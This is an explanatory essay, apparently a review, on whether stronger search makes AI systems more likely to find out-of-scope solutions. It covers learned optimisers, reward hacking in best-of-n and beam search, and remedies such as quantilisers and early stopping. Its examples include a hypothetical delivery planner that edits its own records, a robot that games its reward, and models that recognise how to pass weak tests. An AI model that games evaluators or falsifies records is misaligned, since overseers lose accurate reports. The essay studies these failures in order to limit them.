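# Stronger search and the risk from learned optimisation

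## Search, learned optimisers and intended scope

Search means generating or considering several possible solutions to a problem and keeping those that score best by some criterion. A chess program searches through sequences of moves. Training a neural network is itself a search through possible values of the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs). Some trained networks may also search internally, which AI safety researchers call learned optimisation. A stronger search finds solutions with higher scores. The safety question is whether it is also more likely to find and use solutions that its designers did not intend.

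For example, a parcel firm might use a program to plan its delivery rounds. The firm wants parcels to arrive on time, but nobody can observe every delivery, so it ranks plans by the arrival times in its records. The program can get its plans ranked higher by finding better routes. If it can also edit the records, it can get them ranked higher still by changing the recorded times, without making any delivery faster.

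| Plan | Recorded lateness (minutes per parcel) | Actual lateness (minutes per parcel) |
|---|---|---|
| Present round | 20 | 20 |
| Stops in a better order | 14 | 14 |
| Better order, plus a back road that no driver uses | 11 | 11 |
| Present round, with edited records | 0 | 20 |

The *proxy score* is the measurable quantity that the search improves in place of what the designers want. Here it is recorded lateness, with less lateness counting as a higher score. The *true objective* is what the designers want, as far as someone can measure it separately, as a customer with a watch could here. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the proxy score. In this case it is a short program that reads the records, but it may also be a trained model or a person. The *intended scope* covers the methods, resources and kinds of solution that the designers meant to allow, whether or not they wrote them down.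 Nobody at the firm wrote a rule against editing the records, but the edit is still an *out-of-scope solution* because it scores well by means the designers did not mean to allow.

### Search volume and search efficiency

The 2024 post *searching for searching for search* points out that researchers have no widely accepted definition of search, and concludes that looking for it inside networks may not be worth the effort. The definition above is close to the one in the 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, where a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. A thermostat does not search, because it corrects the temperature without comparing options.

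Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes a related distinction. In selection, a process can try an option, get feedback and try another, and only the final output matters. In control, there is one path through the world, and every choice along it has consequences. The delivery program is doing selection when it compares routes on a map, while a driver choosing turnings in traffic is doing control. One often contains the other, as when a chess program considers many moves before it has to play one. Demski does not claim to have formalised the distinction.

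A search can gain strength from volume, by considering more candidates, or from efficiency, by considering better candidates for the same effort. Chess programs illustrate the difference. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a match between AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, and Stockfish, then a leading conventional engine. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero did not lose a game. It used a neural network to concentrate on the most promising lines. Stockfish later added a neural network too, and examined fewer positions as a result. In the tests in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), version 11 examined about 7.5 million positions a second, while version 12, which had a neural evaluator, examined about 4.6 million. Neither comparison isolates efficiency,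 because the networks also changed how the programs judged a position. Much of the evidence on search and risk has the same problem of mixing better search with better evaluation.

A search can also become more efficient by changing what it searches over. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay, measures the work in bits, so choosing one option out of 2^N takes N bits of optimisation. Ten parcels can be delivered in 3,628,800 different orders, which is about 22 bits. If the addresses lie on three streets, and drivers always finish one street before starting another and visit its houses in a fixed order, only six street orders remain to compare, which is under three bits. Chess masters do something similar when they remember a group of pawns as one unit, and their memory advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly.

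This kind of simplification also limits what the search can find. A planner that can vary only the order of streets will never find a plan that edits the records, however long it runs, but one that searches over every command its computer accepts might.

### Surprising solutions and reward hacking

The back road in the table is surprising because no driver uses it, but it is exactly what the firm hoped the program would find. Surprise alone is therefore not evidence of risk. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare two famous unexpected solutions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that went against what human players learn and proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The other solution came from a robotic arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height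 of the red block's underside, and it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues place both solutions on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

They attribute the flipped block to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. But they also give the basic argument that the algorithm's strength matters. When the specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designers wanted.

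Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, reach a similar view from 26 accounts of surprising results, most of them firsthand and previously undocumented. In their view, the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits. They separate systems that game a flawed score from systems that break a constraint the developers thought their environment enforced. The collection is useful, but because the cases were chosen for surprise, it cannot show how common breakthroughs and exploits are, or whether more search changes the ratio between them.

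*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy score without achieving the true objective. It overlaps with going out of scope, but either can occur without the other. If the delivery program commandeered another company's vans, the firm would be appalled, but this would not be reward hacking because the parcels really would arrive on time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which simulated autonomous cars optimised for average traffic speed blocked the on-ramps to a highway. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Nobody wanted this result, but the cars stayed within scope because any car is allowed to stop.

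Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the true value of a policy π (a rule for what to do in each situation) and J₂(π) for its proxy value. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The delivery table contains such a pair. The edited records rank ahead of the back road on the proxy (0 minutes against 11) but behind it on the true objective (20 minutes against 11).

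A score can leave things out and still pass this test. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no improvement in the reward ever makes the house worse. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot can score higher by cleaning only the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which makes the house worse. But they prove that when the comparison includes every policy, even those that act partly at random, a proxy is always hackable unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does or one of the two rewards rates all policies equally.

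That theorem concerns only whether a bad improvement exists somewhere. It assumes nothing about the path that a search takes, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative. *Correlated Proxies* instead defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under some baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving. If the baseline is the present round, editing the records would not count as reward hacking, because the vans are no later than before. It would count if the drivers saw the perfect records and slowed down. The broader sense given above covers both cases, which seems right because the firm paid for punctual parcels.

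### Search inside a network and search around it

Engineers wrote the search in the delivery program. They could instead have trained a network to produce plans directly, and training might have yielded a network that compares options internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A trained model that fits this description is a *learned optimiser*, or in their term a mesa-optimiser. The definition depends on how a system works, so useful behaviour is not enough. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because the only search took place when a person designed it.

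A learned optimiser ranks options by a *learned objective*, which can differ from the *training objective*, the score or loss that training improves. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for red objects does equally well in training. The two agents behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. A learned delivery planner could therefore go wrong because the records misrepresent when parcels arrive, because the network ranks plans by something other than the records, or both. For example, it might rank plans by distance driven if shorter routes happened to have good recorded times in training.

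Much of today's search runs instead in ordinary code around a model. A program draws many answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, or it expands a tree of moves and uses a network to judge them, as AlphaZero does. This external search is far easier to experiment on because an experimenter can set the number of candidates, read every score and swap the evaluator.

Nobody can directly set how much search a network does internally, and it is hard even to establish that a network searches at all. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that we cannot tell from behaviour in training whether a model searches or gets the same results from a collection of heuristics, although the two may generalise very differently. Asked how often trained networks are learned optimisers, he said he had no idea, but guessed that most systems at the time were not.

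*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) later examined the internal activity of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, after training them on sequences from simulated dynamical systems. Simple decoders could recover the next value from this activity, and they were more accurate at deeper layers and with longer inputs, as one would expect if the network were gradually optimising an internal prediction model. Optimising a prediction is different from weighing plans of action. *Searching for Search* also cautions that a decoder may detect something that merely correlates with what researchers are looking for.

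Results from external search loops apply only partly to search inside a network. In both cases, ranking more options by an imperfect criterion gives more chances to meet an option on which the criterion fails. But an external experiment does not show whether a network searches internally, which depends on how it was trained, or what objective it has learned. The size of the effect may also differ. *Searching for Search* notes that a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each prediction and cannot pass information back to an earlier layer, which rules out algorithms that need many serial steps. A loop in ordinary code can run for as long as its operator allows. Building a search around a model may also make internal search less likely, since Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded search reduces the benefit of learning another.

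### Finding, choosing and harm

For any one out-of-scope solution, the risk splits into three factors:

risk = chance of finding it × chance of choosing it once found × harm if used

Stronger search directly changes the chance of finding a plan that involves editing the records. Suppose the delivery program draws plans independently, and one in a thousand involves such an edit. The chance of finding at least one of these plans is about 10 per cent in a hundred draws and about 63 per cent in a thousand. Making the search more efficient can raise or lower that chance. A generator that has learned what good routes look like will propose fewer edits, whereas one that has learned what produces high recorded scores may propose more.

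Longer search can also expose a fault that was already present in a learned optimiser's objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical optimiser whose objective permits a simple strategy that its designers would like and a complicated one that they would not. The optimiser behaves well while it has found only the simple strategy. If it runs long enough to find the complicated one, and that strategy scores better by the learned objective, it switches to it even though its objective has not changed.

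The chance that a search chooses an exploit it has found depends mainly on its selection rule. A bare search chooses the plan with the highest proxy score, so it chooses a top-scoring exploit as soon as it finds one. Stronger search affects this choice only indirectly, by also finding better legitimate plans that compete with the exploit. No route can match the zero minutes in the edited records. But if the firm gave no extra credit for times below 12 minutes, the back road would tie with the edit, and a program that stopped at the first plan to reach the cap might never find the edit.

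Models can also recognise an exploit without using it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a test in which language models saw a programming task and a submitted solution, but no test results. The models had to judge whether the solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it anyway, and how it could pass those tests while failing the real task. Tuning, including training on human feedback, was associated with a better understanding of the evaluator, even where it partly suppressed open hacking. These results are a good reason to distinguish finding an exploit from choosing to use it, but they do not show what the same models would do in a long search, because the models were only answering direct questions.

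Harm depends on what the solution affects and whether anyone can undo it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues, against the formal work on hackability, that knowing a proxy is hackable does not reveal whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. Where the exploit occurs gives some indication. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes, among other kinds, exploits of surface features (such as a longer answer that pleases the scorer) from exploits of the environment, including logs, tests and the channels through which people observe the system. Editing delivery records is an exploit of the environment, and it leaves the firm no better served and worse informed.

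More search does not by itself increase the harm that a given solution would do. That harm depends partly on whether the planner has write access to the records and whether the firm keeps a backup, which people decide. A stronger search may discover access that someone left open by accident, but this affects the chance of finding a harmful solution, not how much harm the solution would do. These two factors are hardest to separate when a system searches by acting, as in what Demski calls "control". A planner that tests an edit on a copy of the database can find an exploit without using it, but the same test on the live database changes the records.

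## Choosing the best of many answers with an imperfect judge

*Best-of-n* is the simplest way to add search to a language model. A program asks the model the same question n times, an evaluator gives each answer a proxy score, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The evaluator is usually a *reward model*, a network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which ones people would prefer. The language model's weights stay the same and the answers do not influence one another, so changing n changes only the amount of search. This makes best-of-n a good way to test whether more search leads to more out-of-scope solutions.

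### Exploits in a larger sample

Suppose each answer has probability p of being an exploit, and exploits outscore everything else. Best-of-n then returns an exploit whenever the sample contains at least one. All n draws avoid exploits with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of returning an exploit = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001, this gives a chance of about 10 per cent in 100 draws and 63 per cent in 1,000, the same as for the delivery program and its edited records. The calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that no legitimate answer can match an exploit.

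The result changes if the search stops at the first answer that passes a check. Suppose each draw produces an honest answer that passes with probability h and an exploit that passes with probability p. The share of successes that are exploits is then p/(p + h), which does not depend on the number of draws. With p still at 0.1 per cent, exploits make up 9 per cent of successes when h is 1 per cent, but 91 per cent when h is 0.01 per cent.

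Volume matters again if the number of draws is limited, because a search that runs out of draws returns nothing. The table gives illustrative figures for the chance that each kind of search returns an exploit when p is 0.1 per cent.

| Maximum draws | Best-of-n | First pass, easier task (h = 1%) | First pass, harder task (h = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
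| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% | 61% |

On the easier task, the search usually finds an honest answer before an exploit, and most of the extra draws go unused. On the harder task, the search does almost as badly as best-of-n. More draws help honest answers in the same proportion, from 0.9 to 6.1 per cent on the harder task, but from a much lower base.

Task difficulty can therefore matter more than search volume. Raising the limit from 100 draws to 1,000 adds three percentage points on the easier task, while switching to the harder task at 1,000 draws adds more than fifty. Hard problems also tend to get longer searches, so readers can blame search length for exploits that mostly come from a lack of honest solutions.

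### The turnover point

Most reward models are roughly right about ordinary answers and less reliable about unusual ones, rather than having a single exploit that outscores every other answer. Most later work on this problem starts from a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, then used the proxies to select answers. As selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell.

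They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so multiplying a large n by ten adds only about 2.3. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to the true score under best-of-n and another to the true score when reinforcement learning trained the model on the proxy:

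best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Both curves start at zero, the true score before any selection. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy, and larger proxies generally gave better results. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with n, the decline can take a very large number of samples. If the curve peaked at 100 samples, it would return to zero at about five million, though this figure is an extrapolation from the formula, not an observed result.

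The *turnover point* is the amount of search beyond which the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective gets worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as the "hacking threshold". The definition applies to any selection method with an adjustable setting θ, where raising θ increases the expected proxy score and moves the output further from the original model. For best-of-n, θ is n. Hacking occurs if there is a value θ† such that every higher θ gives a lower expected true reward than θ† does. The hacking threshold is the largest such θ†.

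To analyse this, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the model's ordinary answers, where u runs from 0 to 1. The winner of n draws then has probability density n·u^(n−1). Its average percentile is n/(n + 1), which is the 90th percentile for nine draws and the 99th for 99. Increasing n moves probability from percentiles below e^(−1/n) to percentiles above it. At n = 100, this dividing line is almost exactly the 99th percentile. The true score stops improving when the quality gained above the line no longer exceeds the quality lost below it.

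Suppose an evaluator ranks answers perfectly, except that the top 0.1 per cent are worthless, and every other answer's true value equals its percentile, written as a fraction. If we pick the top-ranked of n random answers, its expected true value is n/(n + 1) × 0.999^(n+1). This peaks at n = 31 and falls below the value of a single random answer just short of n = 700. If 5 per cent of answers were worthless, the peak would come at n = 4, so making the fault fifty times rarer raises the best n only about eightfold. This example is also an illustration, and a harsh one, because the answers a real reward model scores highest are seldom all worthless.

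Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem about the general shape of such curves, which they title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It says that the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four regimes:

- the true reward improves steadily
- it improves and then declines, which is reward hacking
- it declines and then improves, which they call "reward grokking"
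- it declines from the start

Steady improvement is one of the four regimes, so the theorem does not make hacking inevitable, despite its title. Which regime occurs depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy score, particularly near the highest scores.

The theorem also needs a condition that its statement leaves out. Khalaf and colleagues claim that the expected true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. A counterexample is a true reward of 1 for answers at proxy percentiles 50 to 60 and 99 to 100, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is then 0.6^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.99^n, which rises from 0.11 at n = 1 to 0.13 at n = 2, falls to 0.09 at n = 7 and then climbs towards 1. The claim holds when the true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, a decline over a small range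 of n does not prove that the expected true reward would keep falling at larger n.

In their first experiment, they generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and used a reward model's scores as the proxy. They built in the fault by setting the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. As n grew, the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell, as expected. With about 50 samples or more, a softer selection rule achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n, even when the fault affected only the top 5 per cent of answers.

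The second experiment used faults that arose in training. Khalaf and colleagues took 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each and used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true objective. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from AlpacaRM, sometimes reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Hacking appeared in some runs. This is better evidence than the first experiment about whether hacking arises without anyone building it in, but the "true" reward is still the output of another network, so an answer that both AlpacaRM and the proxy wrongly score highly counts as a success.

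### Why wrong answers can win in a long search

Questions with definite right answers don't require a second reward model to stand in for the truth. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) divides the sampled answers into correct and incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. In a large sample, typical answers hardly affect the result, because the winner comes from the upper tail of one group's scores.

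Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores is then close to μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean contributes a fixed amount, while the spread is multiplied by a factor that keeps growing with n. Incorrect answers can therefore score worse on average and still produce the winner in a large enough sample, provided their scores vary more. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover formula

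n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, n* is about 259. Raising the mean gap to 1.2 takes it to about 2,981, and so does leaving the mean gap at 1 and narrowing the spread gap to 0.25. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore buy more than ten times as much useful search. The same sensitivity makes the turnover point hard to predict, since a small error in estimating either gap has an equally large effect.

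Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the incorrect maximum catches up, not the exact peak of accuracy. The simple formula also ignores the fact that one group usually has more members than the other. In simulations with normal scores, it nevertheless agreed well with the observed peak. The same reasoning yields four patterns, which match the four regimes that Khalaf and colleagues describe:

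| Group with higher average score | Group with wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls |

Even in the first pattern, an imperfect judge makes extra search less valuable. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that none of n answers is correct is about e^(−np), which shrinks exponentially with n. A perfect judge would fail only when none of the answers is correct. If the judge is imperfect and scores are normally distributed, the failure rate shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of n.

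To test the theory on real models, Yano and colleagues used 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored the answers with existing reward models and simulated best-of-n 1,000 times for each sample size. In 70.8 per cent of the cases they report, correct answers had the higher average score and incorrect answers had the wider spread, a combination that should eventually cause hacking. But accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 samples for all four reward models with tabulated results.

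| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Hacked problems, n = 32 | Hacked problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The last two columns cover only the problems on which hacking occurred, so accuracy had to fall there, and the columns show how large the fall was but not how common. The two sets of results are compatible because the turnover point on many problems may lie well beyond 8,192 samples, and because gains on other problems outweighed the losses. An operator who watched only average accuracy would conclude that more search was safe, even though on some problems the search almost always chose a wrong answer.

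The normal distribution is also a doubtful fit for the scores of incorrect answers, which matter most because the formula for n* depends heavily on their upper tail. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for 41 per cent of the sets of correct answers but under 9 per cent of the sets of incorrect ones. A skewed version passed for 56 per cent of the correct sets and 41 per cent of the incorrect ones. The general argument about tails does not require normal scores, but the formula for n* does.

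Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar trade-off without assuming any particular distribution. They bound the gap in true reward between best-of-n and a good reference policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

shortfall ≲ C/N + √(N·ε²).

Here N is the number of draws, ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary answers, and C measures how poorly those answers cover the good ones. The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a reward model can be accurate on average and still greatly overrate one answer in ten thousand. A small search will probably miss that answer, but ten thousand draws will probably include it. The two terms balance when N is around (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving ε allows only about 1.6 times as much search.

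Huang and colleagues' bounds are worst-case, so they show that best-of-N gets worse as N grows on some problems, not necessarily on all. In their experiments, the result depended heavily on the reward model. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and gave each reward model 8,192 samples. With the smallest reward model, OASST at 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy ended 5.6 per cent below the base model's. With the largest, ARMO-RM at 7 billion, it ended 13.1 per cent above. But larger reward models were not always better. On MATH, a harder set of problems, one with 3 billion parameters raised accuracy by 41.7 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for ARMO-RM.

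### Limiting how far selection can go

Jessica Taylor proposed one remedy, the *quantiliser*, in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser ranks the options in a base distribution, such as a model's ordinary answers, by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than returning the highest-scoring option. If a bad outcome has probability p under the base distribution, its probability under the quantiliser is at most p/q, even if every bad outcome gets a top score. With p = 0.1 per cent and q = 1 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent. By the same argument, for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution.

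Best-of-n has a similar limit for a fixed n, since it multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n. With p = 0.1 per cent and 100 draws, it returns an exploit 9.5 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent limit for a quantiliser with q = 1 per cent. But if more computing power allowed 100,000 draws, best-of-n would almost certainly return an exploit. A quantiliser with the same draws would choose at random among the 1,000 highest-rated. About 100 of these would be exploits, so the risk would stay near 10 per cent.

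The guarantee assumes that the base distribution is already fairly safe and that draws come from it. If bad outcomes are already common, limiting the increase in their probability to a factor of 100 gives no protection, and even a small risk accumulates over repeated decisions. A quantiliser also gives up the best answers, because it cannot distinguish them from exploits. A brilliant solution that appears once in 100,000 draws would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen from that top 1,000.

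*Pessimistic* methods try to be more selective by giving less credit to scores that may be too high. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that discards answers that score below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the chance of accepting an answer increases in proportion to its score. A separate setting, β, limits how far selection can multiply the probability of any answer, much as q does in a quantiliser. For a fixed β, performance can still decline as N grows, but it is guaranteed to stay above a minimum level. The ideal β depends on the evaluator's error and on how well the base model covers good answers, neither of which the operator normally knows.

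On GSM8K, this turned the 5.6 per cent loss with OASST into a 0.9 per cent gain. With ARMO-RM, plain best-of-n did slightly better, at 13.1 per cent against 12.4. Many of the differences between the methods across the tests were not statistically significant. The results fit the theory reasonably well, since caution should help most when the judge is poor and make results somewhat worse when it is good.

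In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead adjust each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on the language model's typical answers. The prediction should be less accurate on unfamiliar answers, so before selecting the winner they multiply the prediction error by a chosen weight and subtract it from the reward. Their tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with OASST as the evaluator and up to 512 samples. The table shows the highest accuracy at any sample size, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

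| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, the only test whose training problems were used for the predictor. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. The reward model, OASST, was apparently so unreliable on those tests that giving its scores any weight made the results worse.

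In one of their examples, a word problem about laundry, a long answer halved the wrong person's load and got the wrong result. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 answers, but the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, which probably made it more unusual and so increased its penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring familiar formatting rather than sound reasoning.

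This approach assumes that unusual answers are the ones the reward model misjudges. The penalty would miss an exploit that looks like a typical answer, and it would count against a correct but original solution. Such a filter would tend to reject a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. The approach also depends on the predictor doing worse on unfamiliar answers. When Yu and colleagues used a larger predictor, it matched the reward model's activity more closely but gave lower final accuracy. They attribute this to the larger predictor becoming good at predicting unfamiliar answers too, which weakened the warning signal.

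*Early stopping* keeps the ordinary selection rule but limits the number of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates the turnover point from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune softer versions of best-of-n. One of these favours higher-scoring candidates without always picking the top one, and a single setting moves it between random choice and strict best-of-n. The main difficulty is getting the true scores, which might come from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every answer. The calibration also depends on later prompts resembling the earlier ones, and a setting that is right on average can be too high or too low for a particular prompt.

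Yano and colleagues avoid the need for true scores by estimating n* separately for each problem as the answers arrive. They fit two bell curves to the proxy scores and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. They stop sampling if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the number of samples has already passed the estimated n*, though never before 32 samples. With a budget of 8,192 samples, this saved 21 to 32 per cent of them. Accuracy over all problems hardly changed for the three Skywork models and rose from 34.3 to 35.0 per cent for the Allen AI model.

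The method has two weaknesses. The first is that the fitted curves can have the wrong labels, because incorrect answers had the higher average score in 11.1 per cent of cases. In 1.4 per cent, correct answers also had the wider spread, so stopping early could prevent a late recovery. The second weakness is that the warning often comes too late. On the hacked problems for the smallest Skywork model, early stopping raised accuracy at the full budget from 3.7 to 7.9 per cent, but taking the best of 32 answers would have given 15.8 per cent.

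## Planning with an imperfect score or model of the world

A best-of-n program compares complete answers, while a planner builds its answer step by step and compares possible sequences of steps. The steps might be the words of a translation or the moves of a game. In the systems below, engineers wrote the search by hand, so they can run it for longer or make it look further ahead without changing anything else. The search can still go wrong if its score favours bad results or if it relies on wrong predictions of what its actions will do.

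### When the most probable translation is empty

A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible next word of a translation, and to stopping. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a translation, and of stopping after the last one, gives the probability of the whole translation, which serves as the proxy score. There are too many possible translations to compare them all, so systems of the late 2010s generally used *beam search*, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the n most probable candidates after each word.

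Beam search often misses the model's most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search that always finds it. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. They ran it on 2,169 sentences from a standard English–German test. The model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of them.

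| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU (overlap with a human translation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one candidate) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For example, suppose the model gives a 0.1 per cent probability to stopping at once, and 70 per cent to each of the twenty words in a good translation. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.08 per cent, so the empty one scores higher. But a beam of ten would normally discard the empty translation at the first step, before comparing it with the good one, because at least ten opening words are more probable than stopping.

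Beam search therefore worked partly because it was too weak to find the answer the model scored highest. Translation quality also starts to fall well before the search is exact. In a test described in the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked with a beam of ten, then fell as wider beams produced translations that were too short.

A larger, more carefully tuned system had less of the problem, but still gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8 per cent of sentences. Dividing the score by the translation's length worked better than forbidding very short translations, which left many outputs only slightly longer than the minimum. On the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could run exact search with this change, it raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, though ordinary beam search with a beam of ten still did slightly better, at 37.0.

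Later methods changed the goal of the search. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a program samples many translations and picks the one that agrees best with the others on average, according to some metric of translation quality. An empty translation agrees with almost nothing, so it should rarely be chosen. But the metric is also imperfect. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Choosing among them with a learned metric called MetricX lowered the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. However, human raters did not rate translations chosen with a single metric above those from greedy decoding.

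Checking the result with a different metric did not reliably reveal the problem. XCOMET-XXL, another learned metric, gave the translations chosen by MetricX 85.5 points and the greedy ones 82.3. Ranking the candidates separately by several metrics and choosing the one with the best average rank did help. Human raters scored those translations significantly better than greedy ones, presumably because a translation that one metric overrates is less likely to be overrated by all of them. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) proposes a remedy based on matrix algebra.

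### Errors that grow as a game program looks ahead

Conventional chess programs use *minimax* search. They look some number of moves ahead, estimate who is winning in each position they reach, and work backwards, assuming that the opponent always picks the move that is worst for the program and that the program always picks the move that is best for itself. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which a deeper search unexpectedly chose worse moves, a phenomenon now known as *lookahead pathology*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) gives a history of this work.

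A two-level tree is enough to show the effect. Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program is winning after either reply to A. After B, one reply leaves it winning and the other leaves it losing, so B loses against a good opponent. The program misjudges any position 10 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent.

| | Move A (wins) | Move B (loses) |
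|---|---|---|
| True results of the two replies | Win, win | Win, loss |
| Chance of judging the move correctly at once | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of judging it correctly from the replies | 81% | 91% |

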